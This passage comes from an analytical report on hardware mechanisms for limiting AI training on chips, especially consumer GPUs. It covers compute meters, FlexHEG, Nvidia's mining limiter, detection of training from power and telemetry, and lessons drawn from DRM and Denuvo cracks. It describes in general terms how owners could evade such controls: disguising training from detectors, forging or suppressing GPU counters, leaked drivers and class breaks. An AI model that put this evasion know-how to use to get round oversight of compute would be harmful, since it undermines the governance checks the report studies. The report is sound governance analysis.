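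The owner could get around these rules by copying the finished weights to an ordinary computer and continuing to train them there. Petrie and colleagues expect this to add no more ability than a roughly tenfold increase in training computation would, so they suggest setting the limits cautiously. Cautious limits may be enough to restrict how capable models become, but they don't protect a model's safeguards from this further training.

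FlexHEG could prevent this if powerful models could leave a FlexHEG device only when encrypted for use on another. If that rule applied to every new model above some size, it would effectively ban developers from publishing open weights for those models. It would probably limit home fine-tuning more than a meter on the owner's graphics card would, but it couldn't recall weights that are already public.

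### How ready the designs are

Ansari's April 2026 review rates 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale based on technology readiness levels, a standard measure of technical maturity that runs from 1 to 9.

| Rating | Readiness level | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | 7–9 | Working prototypes or products exist | Cloud billing records, physical inspections |
| Near-term | 4–6 | Needs engineering but no basic research | Chip registries, location checks by software |
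| Requires R&D | 2–3 | Plausible, but no working prototype | Compute meters, off-switches, FlexHEG |
| Speculative | 1 | An idea with no clear way to build it | Networking limits inside chips, training runs that several countries must approve |

Compute meters rate poorly even though an H100 already counts its own floating-point operations. Nvidia designed those counters for debugging, and firmware can access them. Adapting them would be the cheapest way to build a meter, but Ansari considers it the weakest against someone determined to cheat. Nobody has manufactured Petrie's blocks or a FlexHEG device, or tested either against physical attacks. Nobody has published figures for how much FlexHEG would slow a chip by passing all its data through another processor. The slowdown could matter a lot for home fine-tuning, which often copies a model's layers to the graphics card repeatedly.

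*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (July 2026) described most enforcement mechanisms as policy proposals rather than designs that engineers could build. However, researchers have considered using existing parts. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes options ranging from new chip circuits to retrofitted hardware and firmware changes.

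Ansari takes the timetable for compute meters from CNAS, which estimated that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop secure hardware, and that the hardware would take another 4 years to spread widely enough. If the companies began at the end of 2026, the hardware would come into widespread use between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. AI tools might shorten the design work, but customers would still take years to replace their chips.

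The delay matters because these plans depend on only a few companies being able to make advanced chips. If other countries built competitive factories, buyers could choose chips without meters. Ansari estimates that this concentration of chipmaking will end in about 2032 on pessimistic assumptions and 2036 on optimistic ones. These dates and the ratings are one researcher's judgement of published work, and chip makers or governments may have made more progress in secret.

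### Heim's cautions and the case for inspections

Lennart Heim, a researcher who studies how governments can regulate computing power, has helped develop these ideas and warned about their limits. He is one of the RAND paper's seven authors, according to Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*. The RAND paper says that the H100's existing security features do not protect the GPU itself from physical attack, and it calls for more research into hardware that stays secure in an adversary's hands. Ansari quotes a 2024 paper by Sastry, Heim and colleagues that calls remote enforcement through hardware "highly speculative" and "unproven". The 2024 paper adds that each year people can train a model of a given ability with less, cheaper and more decentralised computing power, which makes training harder to govern.

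Heim, Anderljung and Belfield have also warned that intrusive controls could infringe civil liberties, and that central control of computing power could entrench the companies and states that already have the most of it.

Rohlf (2024) offers a more technical critique of the CNAS and RAND designs, which Rohlf says closely resemble digital rights management. Rohlf argues that the cost of defeating such a mechanism must grow with the number of chips. A shared software flaw would allow a class break, in which one attack works on every chip with the flaw, and the chips would be hard to repair once an attacker had them. Unless every sufficiently powerful GPU has the mechanism, people who want to avoid it will buy one without it.

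Proponents have reasonable answers to some of these objections. Petrie's blocks are meant to make the cost of a physical attack rise with the number of chips attacked, and CNAS's module forces owners to install repairs. To guard against abuse, Petrie and colleagues would publish FlexHEG's full design and could require several major states to approve every rule. They acknowledge that a worldwide system for controlling computation would still have significant potential for abuse. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists protection from tampering, owners' privacy, cost and lead time as unsolved research problems.

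The main reply to the worry about physical attacks is that chips don't have to withstand every attack if inspectors can tell when they have been tampered with. CNAS recommends starting with tamper-evident chips, for places that inspectors can visit occasionally, and working towards tamper-proof chips later.

Inspecting a random sample of chips for tampering can work well in a data centre. Suppose an operator has 10,000 chips and has tampered with 500 of them. An inspector who examines 60 at random has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.95^60) of finding at least one that was tampered with. One is enough to expose the operator, who is responsible for all 500.

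Nvidia has started to combine technical checks with inspections in this way, though only to find out where its chips are. On 30 November 2026, it announced that non-US cloud companies renting out its data-centre GPUs must prove where those GPUs are (TechPowerUp, *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers*). Nvidia will also send inspectors, according to *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* (Udinmwen, 2026). Cloud companies that want to keep buying Nvidia's chips have good reason to cooperate.

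### Meters in home computers

Inspections would achieve much less in homes. Suppose 10 million households own a graphics card with a meter, and 10,000 of them have tampered with it. Inspectors who visited 10,000 of these households at random would find about 10 offenders, and finding them would not help identify the other 9,990. Similarly, according to *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), checks on AI development in data centres are possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort, but detailed rules for mobile devices in sensitive areas such as weapons are likely to face severe political obstacles.

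Even without inspections, Petrie's blocks might deter most owners, because few hobbyists could alter thousands of microscopic circuits and nobody could share the alterations as a download. But Petrie's stated aim is to stop the unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more, chiefly by something like a secret project with a billion-dollar budget. An attack that took months and unlocked one chip wouldn't threaten that aim, but it would be enough to let someone fine-tune a model at home.

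The blocks also suit machines that run continuously. Their allowance returns to zero whenever the power goes off, so a PC that its owner shuts down every night would lose the unused part of its licence and need a new one in the morning. A PC without an internet connection couldn't use its graphics card unless the owner carried the licence over on another device. Petrie's alternative to random numbers is a permanent counter with room for about 2,000 licences, enough for one a day for five years. A home PC that started three times a day would use them up in less than two years. Engineers could design a block that kept its allowance when the power went off, but they would have to stop the owner from tampering with the stored value.

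Older hardware without meters is a bigger problem at home than in a data centre. According to an estimate by Emberson and Owen that Petrie cites, the total computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles every 10 months. If that continued for four years and every new chip had a meter, the old chips would provide only about 4% of the total. A regulator worried about the largest training runs could probably accept that. But an old graphics card at home would still run as fast as before, and its owner would have a reason to keep it or to sell it to someone who wanted a card without a meter. Meters in new cards could start to matter only after many years, once the old cards had broken or had too little memory for newer models.

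To help judge the size of the allowance, the table compares three kinds of ordinary use with the 80-minute fine-tuning job. The speed for games is an assumption, because games use a card differently from training.

| A month of ordinary use | FLOP | Fine-tuning jobs that the same allowance would permit |
|---|---|---|
| Games for 3 hours a day, at 10^13 FLOP per second | 3.2 × 10^18 | Nearly 7 |
| An 8-billion-parameter model processing 10 million tokens a day, for instance as a coding assistant | 4.8 × 10^18 | 10 |
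| Demanding work such as 3D rendering for 8 hours a day, at 10^14 FLOP per second | 8.6 × 10^19 | 180 |

Even the gamer's allowance is more than 10,000 times the compute needed for one training pass through Qi and colleagues' ten examples. A regulator could set a separate, much smaller allowance for training, but the chip would then have to recognise training by the pattern of its calculations.

A loose cap could still restrict training runs that pool many home computers. If each card could do at most 10^19 FLOP a month, reaching the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP within a month would take a million cards rather than 39,000. But a regulator can already approach the organisers of such a run without putting a meter in every card.

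The designers make few claims about home use. CNAS would apply its mechanisms mainly to data-centre chips. It sees a possible role for limited versions on consumer GPUs if governments ever restrict exports of those GPUs, but would prefer chip makers to avoid the need by making consumer and data-centre designs more distinct. Petrie and colleagues argue that people with bad intentions can nearly always find some unrestricted computing power, so "imposing restrictions on small-scale computation is practically always largely futile". They would leave it to the intelligence agencies to deal with anyone who stockpiled consumer GPUs.

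## Limits already shipped on consumer accelerators

Nvidia has sold graphics cards that detect one kind of calculation, used in cryptocurrency mining, and slow it down. This limit is the closest precedent for restricting what owners compute on their own cards. Other consumer chips limit AI work less selectively, by running it slowly, coming without software for training, or having no circuits for it.

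### Nvidia's mining limiter

In early 2021 gamers struggled to buy graphics cards, partly because people were using them to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Miners repeat a fixed calculation, called a hash, in the hope of earning coins. Nvidia's RTX 3060 went on sale on 25 February 2021. Its driver (the software that controls the card) was designed to detect "specific attributes" of Ethereum's mining algorithm and cut the mining rate by about 50%, according to Nvidia's *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*. Nvidia launched a separate line of cards for miners at the same time, so it probably also had a commercial reason to keep the two markets apart.

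Nvidia said that a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the card's firmware would stop owners from removing the limit. According to XDA Developers' *Ethereum mining restrictions on NVIDIA GeForce RTX 3060 unlocked*, it also said that installing an older driver would not restore the full rate. The card accepted only drivers signed by Nvidia, and at launch every signed driver for it contained the limiter.

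AnandTech's *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware* predicted in February 2021 that miners would have to hack only one driver to remove the mining limit from every RTX 3060. They didn't have to hack any, because in March Nvidia gave developers and Windows testers a preview driver that lacked much of the limiting code. The card accepted the driver because its signature was genuine. *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* (Smith, 2021) reported the mistake on 16 March, 19 days after the card went on sale.

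Nvidia said the driver "inadvertently included code used for internal development" and withdrew it, but people had already made copies, which had no expiry date. With the driver, the card could mine at its full rate of about 50 million hashes per second, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia pulls dev driver that bypasses mining limiter*, and Smith put the profit at around $5 a day. Some of the limiter's other checks still worked. The driver also ran only on Windows, while industrial miners preferred Linux, so the leak probably helped home miners most.

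Nvidia used a limiter called Lite Hash Rate on other cards in the same series, and it lasted longer. A mining program called NBMiner raised the mining rate to 70% of full speed. In 2022, after about a year, the mining company NiceHash released software that removed the limit completely on at least one model. PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked* reports that an RTX 3080 Ti went from 85–88 million hashes per second to 117 million. Some RTX 3060 owners saw no improvement. Owners only had to install a program, although criminals had been spreading malware disguised as unlocking tools. Ethereum ended mining that September, so the limiter no longer served a purpose.

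A year of partial protection may have been worthwhile for Nvidia, which was trying to get through a shortage. Halving the mining rate also hurts miners a lot, because they buy cards for the daily income. Halving the training speed would hardly bother someone who wants to fine-tune a model once, since fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens would take 160 minutes instead of 80. A training limiter would have to stop the job almost completely, and keep doing so for as long as the result mattered to anyone.

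### Slower cards for China

The United States restricts exports of fast AI chips to China, and Nvidia's best gaming cards are fast enough to be covered. For the RTX 4090D, a version of the RTX 4090 made for China, Nvidia switched off part of the chip, leaving 14,592 of the usual 16,384 general-purpose cores. According to TechPowerUp, Nvidia also added firmware and driver limits and a separate device identity to stop owners from turning the card into an RTX 4090.

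Nvidia kept the full hardware in the next model, the RTX 5090D, and reduced only its AI performance, by 29%, from 3,352 trillion operations per second to 2,375 trillion. Tom's Hardware's *RTX 5090D overclocked to 3.4 GHz consumes 1,000W*, published after the launch, describes this as a limit in the driver. Even if the reduction applied in full to training, the 80-minute job would take about 113 minutes.

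Several news sites also reported that the RTX 5090D locks three seconds after it detects certain AI or mining work, and that it does not work alongside other cards. The second restriction would matter for training because it would stop owners from building small clusters. The evidence for both is thin, since Tom's Hardware's *China-tailored RTX 5090D has AI and cryptomining limiters* and HotHardware's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090D For China Spotted With Crypto And AI Locks* rely on the same pre-launch post on the Chinese forum Chiphell. Nvidia does not appear to have confirmed either restriction.

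A later review, summarised in Khan's *China-Exclusive RTX 5090 D V2 Benchmarks Reveal 2% Slower Gaming Performance*, included AI tests of the RTX 5090D and its successor and mentioned no lock. This doesn't settle whether a lock exists, because the tests included running language models, and the forum user had apparently said that generative AI was unaffected. The review also didn't cover several cards working together.

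Nvidia went back to cutting the hardware for that successor, the RTX 5090D V2. It has 24 GB of memory instead of 32, and according to leaks reported in SlashGear's *Why The RTX 5090 Gaming GPU Is Banned In China*, its memory is also slower, to stay under a new limit on memory speed. In the review's AI tests, it was up to 10% slower than the RTX 5090D. Owners can't restore missing memory with a driver, so this limit should last longer than one in software. Jon Peddie Research's *Second best not good enough says China* reports that China later blocked the card.

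All three cards are slower at AI work in general, and their documented limits don't single out training. Nvidia could set such limits without detecting what the owner was doing, but the limits slow running a chatbot as much as fine-tuning a model.

### Apple's Neural Engine

Apple's chips contain an AI accelerator called the Neural Engine, which apps reach through Core ML, Apple's software for running finished models. *Orion* (Kumaresan, 2026) notes that developers cannot use Core ML to calculate the weight changes that training requires, and that no public framework trains language models on the Neural Engine.

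In March 2026 a developer known as maderix publicly trained small networks on the Apple Neural Engine anyway. Maderix's earlier benchmarks, reported in *Inside the M4 Apple Neural Engine, Part 2*, measured a peak of 19 trillion operations per second at 2.8 watts on a Mac Mini. (Apple advertises 38 trillion, but for 8-bit numbers, which the chip converts to 16 bits before calculating.) Training ran at about 5–9% of peak, according to the project notes, *ANE Training*, with many operations still running on the main processor. If that means the measured peak, training ran at 1 to 1.7 trillion operations per second, and a good consumer graphics card is 60 to 100 times as fast.

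Kumaresan built on this work and trained a 110-million-parameter model for 1,000 steps in 22 minutes on a more powerful Mac, again with help from the main processor. An 8-billion-parameter model is about 70 times larger.

According to the developer's account, quoted in *Inside the M4 Apple Neural Engine, Part 1* on Hacker News, maderix and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 worked "as a pair" on the reverse engineering, the benchmarks and the training code. It isn't clear from that account how they divided the work, but makers who rely on a chip being hard to understand should expect that difficulty to protect them less as AI models improve.

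Some press coverage described the project as a way around Apple's restrictions. Notebookcheck's *Developer bypasses Apple's restrictions to unlock the M4's true AI potential* credited the work to someone else and presented 15.8 trillion operations per second as newly unlocked training power. According to the project notes, some coverage overstated what the work meant, and the project does not replace GPU training for anything beyond small research models.

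"Restrictions" is also a misleading word for what the developers faced. Kumaresan lists 20 obstacles, mostly unsupported operations, undocumented file formats and strict rules about memory, rather than security checks that require a key or signature. The most serious was that the Neural Engine treats a model's weights as fixed, as one would expect of hardware designed for inference. Every training step therefore meant preparing the model again, which took 4.2 seconds per step at first and about half a second after Kumaresan's improvements.

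*Apple Neural Engine*, a 2026 guide to the hardware, reports that other programmers had gained access to the Neural Engine before, and that one had written a Linux driver for it. A Hacker News commenter who claimed to have worked on Apple's developer tools said that Apple makes some effort to keep such details hard to work out, so the obscurity may be partly deliberate. But Apple's own MLX framework trains models on the GPU in the same chips, so Apple probably wasn't trying to prevent training. The case shows that outsiders can supply missing software, but it is poor evidence of how well a real lock on the Neural Engine would work.

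### Chips with one model built in

A chip maker can also leave out the hardware that training needs. Taalas makes chips with a single model's weights permanently in the silicon, so the owner couldn't fine-tune the model even with a leaked driver or forged licence. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* gives the chips' speed as about 17,000 tokens per second for each user, roughly ten times that of a GPU. *Physical Foundation Models* (2026) goes further, suggesting that weights be stored in the shape or material of the device itself.

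The main obstacle to hardwiring a large language model into a chip is manufacturing. *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (2025) estimates that a straightforward design would need more than 200 sets of photomasks, the stencils used to print a chip's circuits, and proposes one that needs far fewer.

*Exstill* (2026) describes a compromise that fixes the model's architecture (the sequence of calculations) in the chip but lets the owner load different weights. The owner can then install a new version of the model without replacing the chip. Loadable weights would make the chip useless as a training limit, because an owner could fine-tune the weights on another computer and load the result. Even a chip with fixed weights could run a modified model if it had enough writable memory for an adapter trained elsewhere.

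So these chips limit training only for people who own no other hardware that can train models. They might suit a toy, a car or a cheap phone. A maker that wants to keep selling general-purpose graphics cards would have to detect training while it runs, as Nvidia did with mining.

### How to recognise training

Inference uses only the forward pass, while training also uses a backward pass and then an optimiser update, which changes the weights. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, found that the optimiser update stands out the most. The chip spends much of this phase waiting for memory rather than calculating, so its power use dips briefly and then rises again when the next step begins.

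Training and inference also differ in power use. Training on a text takes about three times as much energy as reading it, because of the backward pass. In data centres, many chips reach their peak power at the same time during training. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites a study in which this left about 3% of the rated power unused, compared with about 21% for inference.

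Memory use is a clue to full fine-tuning, but a much weaker one when the owner trains only an adapter. Network traffic can also indicate training. According to *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a large training run keeps thousands of chips almost constantly busy, with regular patterns of messages between them and little traffic to the outside world. A single card at home exchanges no such messages, so a monitor there has less evidence to use.

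### What the 95% figure measured

The 95% accuracy that policy papers often cite for this kind of detection measures how well a classifier told types of deep learning model apart. Ansari, for example, states that classifiers identified AI training with 95% accuracy. The figure goes back to *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques* (Weiss, McDonald and colleagues, 2022), which used recordings of 3,430 deep learning jobs from a computing centre at MIT and classified each job by the kind of model it used. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (2022), which introduced the task, lists 26 kinds. The result shows that power, temperature and memory readings reveal a lot about a job when nobody is trying to hide it. It doesn't show how well those readings separate training from inference.

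*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) listed detection that works despite deliberate disguise as an open problem. In April 2026, Ansari wrote that nobody had tested it systematically, but three papers have done so since.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, read nine of a GPU's built-in counters, including power, temperature and memory use, once a second. They made 1,404 recordings on nine Nvidia GPU models, three of them consumer cards, and over five rounds they improved the methods of disguising training and the detector in turn. Gargiulo and Kulp instead clamped a current sensor around the power cable of one H200, a data-centre GPU, so the readings didn't depend on software that the operator controls. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used the same kind of sensor but trained the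 detector only on the operator's declared work, so that it raised an alarm at anything else.

| Test | Result without disguise | Result against disguised training |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari, June 2026 | 98.2% of recordings classified correctly | 43–87% detected for the hardest disguises, when new to the detector |
| Gargiulo and Kulp, September 2026 | 97% classified correctly | At least 99% detected for three disguises; 48–88% for the fourth, or at least 98% with an added rule |
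| Kimpson, November 2026 | At least 99.9% of training detected | At least 99.9% detected for all five disguises |

These results are good, and better than the governance literature had led people to expect, but the tests had limits. Gargiulo and Kulp tested a single GPU, as did Kimpson, who did not test an operator who adjusts the disguise after studying the detector. Rahman and Tajdari did give the evader inside knowledge of an earlier detector, and their lowest figures come from those tests. They also found that training is easier to hide on one GPU than across several, and home users usually have only one.

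In Gargiulo and Kulp's tests, disguising training reduced its speed by 28% to 69%. That could add enormous costs for a company training a leading model. The 80-minute home job would take about two to four and a half hours.

### Why most alarms would be false

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if training is rare. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 jobs are training, and that the detector is wrong about 5% of training jobs and 5% of all others:

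| | Flagged as training | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 100 training jobs | 95 | 5 |
| 9,900 other jobs | 495 | 9,405 |

The detector flags 590 jobs, and only 95 of them, or 16%, are training.

Rahman and Tajdari's detector does somewhat better. It caught 98.9% of training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other work. In their data, 97% of its flags were correct, but more than half of that data was training. If 1% of jobs were training, about 25% of the flags would be correct. If one job in 1,000 were training, which may be closer to the truth for gaming PCs, about 3% would be correct. For 90% of flags to be correct at the 1% level, a detector that catches 95% of training could wrongly flag only about one in 1,000 other jobs.

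*Governing Through the Cloud* warns that even a 5% error rate may be too high for cloud companies, given the possible consequences of a report to a regulator. A cloud company can ask the customer what the job was before reporting it. A driver that automatically slows the card, with the same error rate, would slow one harmless job in twenty, and the owner might never find out why.

Kimpson's method produced far fewer false alarms, one in 8.8 hours of declared work, but someone has to record the permitted work first. When Kimpson left the idle state out of the recordings, the alarm was on for 99.97% of the time the GPU sat idle. A data centre that serves one model all day could provide a complete set of recordings, but the owner of a gaming PC keeps installing new games and programs, and each might look like forbidden work until someone recorded it. The method can also fail without warning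 if the recordings contain training.

### Why mining was an easier target

Nvidia's limiter on Ethereum mining failed, even though Nvidia could look for features of one algorithm and leave all other workloads alone. Mining repeated the same narrow calculation for months, and miners couldn't replace it with a different one because the network accepted only the correct result.

Training doesn't have such a distinctive calculation. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements showing that matrix multiplication makes up over 90% of a language model's arithmetic, in both training and inference. Scientific programs use it too, and so do games, because Nvidia's cards use AI to sharpen their images. A driver that slowed matrix multiplication would slow all of these. To single out training, the driver would have to rely on the pattern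 of phases over time, which varies with the model, the training method and the card.

The owner also controls the machine that takes the readings. Monfared and colleagues point out that someone with full control of a computer can reset, forge or suppress the GPU's counters. Rahman and Tajdari accept this and say their detector needs tamper-proof counters, a signed channel for the readings and secure boot for the monitoring program. An outside sensor avoids the problem in a data centre with inspectors, but an owner at home could unclip it.

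Monfared and colleagues tried to measure GPU load without trusted counters by sending the GPU timed puzzles. A late answer suggests that the GPU is busy with something else. This method doesn't identify the workload, and the owner can avoid the puzzles by going offline.

Small training jobs can also finish before a limiter reacts. Kimpson's monitor took a median of 3 seconds to raise an alarm, fast enough to interrupt nearly any useful training run. But a good consumer card would need only about 2.4 seconds to train an 8-billion-parameter model once on ten examples like Qi and colleagues', and about 24 seconds for ten passes. An automatic limiter would have to act before the run ended, on very little evidence, whereas a mining limiter could wait an hour before slowing the card and still remove most of the miner's profit.

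## What software copy protection shows

Game publishers and film studios have tried for decades to control what buyers do with files on their own machines. Their technical measures, known as digital rights management (DRM), have a much longer record than limits on graphics cards.

DRM has the same basic difficulty as a training limit, because the person it restrains owns the machine. A buyer's player must decrypt a film disc to play it, so the buyer's machine must hold both the key and the film.

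### The darknet argument

In 2002, four Microsoft researchers, who were giving their own opinions and not the company's, argued that copy protection cannot keep popular files from spreading. Biddle, England and colleagues, in *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, used "darknet" to mean all the ways in which people share copies, from file-sharing programs to discs that friends hand to each other. Their argument has three premises:

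1. Some users will get hold of any widely distributed file in a form that they can copy.
2. Users will copy files if they can and if the files interest them.
3. Fast connections link users to one another.

If all three conditions hold, a lock has to stop every user, because anyone who gets past it can supply copies to the rest. A stronger lock may delay the first leak, but it does nothing about copies already circulating.

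The claim that somebody will always get a copy rests on experience rather than proof. Biddle and colleagues noted that people had broken every software copy-protection system used until then, though they also wrote that DRM typically gave protection for "months to years". They limited the claim to products that reach thousands or millions of practically anonymous people. That excludes military secrets and, by the same reasoning, a model that runs only on its developer's servers, but it includes an encrypted model that anyone can run at home.

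People do not always copy what they can. Many pay for a game even when a free copy exists, and someone who can download an open-weight model that is nearly as good has little reason to bypass the protection on a better one. This is more reassuring for a game publisher than for a regulator, because a publisher can lose a fifth of its sales and still make a profit, while a regulator may be worried about a handful of owners who bypass the limits.

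Slow connections limited the sharing of large files in 2002, when most people used 56-kilobit modems. A 4-gigabyte file, the size of a compressed 8-billion-parameter model, would have taken six and a half days to download. At 100 megabits per second, it takes a little over five minutes. DeepSeek v3, with 671 billion parameters, would take about seven and a half hours at that speed if stored at 4 bits per weight.

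Biddle and colleagues considered legal action the most powerful threat to the darknet. It had closed the early websites that offered music files and badly damaged Napster, a file-sharing service with a central index. They argued that even weak DRM would work very well if the law broke the darknet up into isolated groups of friends, but that even sophisticated DRM would be useless if copies reached everyone instantly. The value of DRM therefore depends partly on how fast copies spread, which its designer doesn't control.

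The argument applies to tools as well as content. After someone broke the encryption on DVDs, the decryption code spread through websites, newsgroups and T-shirts, although US law in principle made it a crime to develop such tools. People could share a program that switches off a training limit in the same way. Unlocked weights would be even harder to contain, because nobody would have to alter a device to use them.

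Biddle and colleagues thought it was easier to tie a program to one machine than to protect a film. The program only needs checks that are hard to remove, while a film player also has to keep a secret hidden. A training limit in a graphics driver is closer to the tied program, and encrypted weights are closer to the film.

### A detector in every device

Another proposal from that time closely resembles a training limiter. Every music or film player would check each file for a hidden mark and refuse to play marked files that had no licence. A bill in the US Senate had recently taken a step in this direction.

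Biddle and colleagues predicted that such detectors would fail for both commercial and technical reasons. DRM at least gives buyers access to new films, but a detector only restricts what a device can do, so buyers would choose a device without one unless the law forced every maker to include it. PC owners could replace a detector built into software. A detector in the hardware would be "ineffective within days of deployment", while buyers expected to keep the hardware for years.

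The commercial objection applies fully to a training limiter, which would make a graphics card less useful to its buyer and offer nothing in return. The prediction of "days" is probably too pessimistic. It was based on the assumption that all the detectors would share one secret key, which somebody would soon extract and publish. A limiter that recognises training from the pattern of a chip's work needs no such key. Nvidia's later mining limiter gave at least partial protection for about a year.

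### When a break is worth using

A simple test helps to compare locks. It is only an illustration, and all the figures in it are invented. A break is worth using when

(one-off cost ÷ number of users) + cost per user < value to each user

Suppose a team spends $100,000 breaking a game's copy protection, 10,000 people use the result, and each spends $20 worth of time and trouble on it. The cost per user is $100,000 ÷ 10,000 + $20 = $30, which makes the break worthwhile for a $70 game but not for a $25 one. With only 1,000 users, the cost would be $120 each, and the break wouldn't be worthwhile for the $70 game either.

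A designer who makes the lock ten times as hard to break raises the one-off cost of breaking it to $1 million. With 10,000 users, the total cost per user rises from $30 to $120, but with a million users it rises only from $20.10 to $21. Harder locks therefore work best on products that few people want to unlock. For a popular product, the designer has to raise the cost that recurs for each user, for example by making every owner do delicate physical work on their own chip, as Petrie's security blocks are meant to do.

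The test is too favorable to the designer because many people who break locks do it for the challenge or for a research paper and give the result away. Users then pay only the $20, and a higher one-off cost only makes them wait longer for the break.

The price of alternatives also matters, because nobody will pay more to break a limit than to get the same result another way. If renting an unrestricted GPU for one fine-tuning job costs $5, an owner has no reason to spend $30 unlocking a card at home. The owner would rent instead, and the limit on the card would stay intact without having prevented the training.

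### What a few weeks are worth to a game publisher

The best evidence on the value of delay comes from Denuvo, a program that publishers add to PC games to make them hard to alter and so hard to copy. William Volckmann, a researcher at the University of North Carolina, studied 86 Denuvo games released on the online store Steam. KitGuru's *Study shows Denuvo is only effective up to 12 weeks after release* gives the release period as September 2014 to the end of 2022.

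Volckmann compared the sales of games cracked early with those of games cracked late, because cracked and uncracked games could differ in popularity, which would make comparing them misleading. Some cracks appear within days and others take months, and a publisher can't predict which it will get. "I exploit the randomness with which Denuvo is cracked", Volckmann explains in a passage quoted by TweakTown. If the timing is close to random, any difference in later sales is probably due to piracy.

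Publishers rarely release weekly sales figures, so Volckmann estimated sales from the number of user reviews and players on Steam. Slashdot's *The True Cost of Game Piracy* gives the losses for games cracked in the first week and after six weeks. The last column applies the estimates to an imaginary game that would earn $50 million if nobody cracked it.

| When the crack appears | Estimated loss of revenue | Loss on a $50 million game |
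|---|---|---|
| In the first week | About 20% | $10 million |
| After six weeks | About 5% | $2.5 million |
| After twelve weeks | Almost none | Almost none |

For this game, copy protection that lasted six weeks instead of a few days would be worth $7.5 million. heise online's *Games* reports an average loss of 15% over the first twelve weeks, with a median of 20%.

These estimates have weaknesses. If crackers go after the most eagerly awaited games first, the timing of cracks isn't random. Reviews and player counts are also imperfect measures of revenue, since they don't show what each buyer paid. But the pattern is plausible, because big games earn much of their money soon after release. According to heise online, Volckmann concludes that publishers could remove Denuvo after twelve weeks "with minimal losses" and might win back customers who dislike it. Some publishers already do something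 similar. Square Enix often removes the protection about six months after release, according to InternetUA's *Denuvo тріщить по швах* (2026).

### Denuvo's collapse in 2026

Predictions about Denuvo's copy protection have often been wrong. In January 2016 the Chinese cracking group 3DM predicted that pirated games would disappear within two years (iGuRu.gr, *The Scene, δέκα χρόνια μετά*, 2026). In October 2017 a cracker defeated the protection on one game within a day of its release (Schneier, *Denuvo DRM Cracked within a Day of Release*, 2017). Denuvo recovered, and publishers kept buying it.

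Crackers weakened Denuvo more seriously in 2026 with the hypervisor bypass, a method they had developed at the end of 2025. It leaves Denuvo in the game but makes it ineffective. By March they were releasing bypasses for major games such as Resident Evil Requiem and Crimson Desert within hours of launch, according to TechSpot. One group, DenuvOwO, was releasing dozens a day, mostly for older games.

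In April, PCGamesN's *Denuvo dealt major blow* reported a popular cracking forum's claim that the protection on every Denuvo game had been defeated, except on those for virtual-reality headsets. A bypass for Capcom's Pragmata appeared two days before the game went on sale. This was a class break, in which one discovery made the whole catalogue vulnerable, though crackers still had to prepare each game separately.

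The bypass was cheap to develop but expensive to use, because players had to switch off some of Windows' security features, which left their PCs more exposed to malicious software. Traditional cracks, which remove Denuvo's checks from the game, take more skill to make but don't require this. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a bypass costs $10,000 to develop and $40 per user in risk and trouble, and that a traditional crack costs $100,000 and $5:

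| Number of users | Bypass, cost for each | Traditional crack, cost for each |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $50 | $105 |
| 10,000 | $41 | $15 |
| 100,000 | $40.10 | $6 |

On these figures, the bypass is the better option for an obscure game and the traditional crack is better for a popular one, but players of major games often had both. According to InternetUA, an anonymous cracker called voices38 released a traditional crack for Pragmata about a month after the bypass.

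Irdeto, the company that owns Denuvo, said at the end of March that it was "already working on updated security versions" of the affected games. It promised that the changes would not slow games down or move Denuvo below the operating system, where the bypass works. Any changes it made didn't stop the traditional cracks. These came faster over the summer, and voices38 released five in one day in early September, according to Van der Sar in *Denuvo Sues Game Cracker ‘voices38’ for Bypassing its Anti-Tamper DRM*.

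Denuvo then sued voices38 in the United States in mid-September over 26 games, under a law against breaking digital locks. This was apparently Denuvo's first US lawsuit against a cracker. By the time Denuvo filed it, voices38 had cracked more games that weren't on the list. Denuvo didn't know who voices38 was and hoped to find out from Reddit, Discord and Valve, the company that runs Steam.

Soon after the lawsuit, by 28 September, the group behind the hypervisor bypasses had reportedly shut down, and one member mentioned legal action as a concern (TweakTown's *Piracy group behind hypervisor-based Denuvo bypasses disbands following Denuvo's lawsuit against voices38* (2026)). But voices38 promised to carry on, according to GamesRadar+'s *Facing lawsuit from Denuvo, pirate who cracked the anti-piracy tool*. By 28 November, Denuvo's requests for information had failed to identify voices38, and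 the company planned to try internet providers and cryptocurrency services next (Sobiraj's *Denuvo versus voices38* (2026)).

By autumn 2026, the threat of a lawsuit had stopped one supplier from producing more bypasses. That may help publishers with their next games, but it couldn't remove the bypasses and cracks people had already downloaded. A regulator could similarly deter some developers of tools that remove a training limit, but a single anonymous developer who continued could supply everyone else.

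### Films inside a secure enclave

Denuvo runs as ordinary software on the player's PC. Ultra HD Blu-ray, the disc format for 4K films, is a better test of the schemes for encrypted weights, because its DRM ran inside a trusted execution environment on the buyer's computer.

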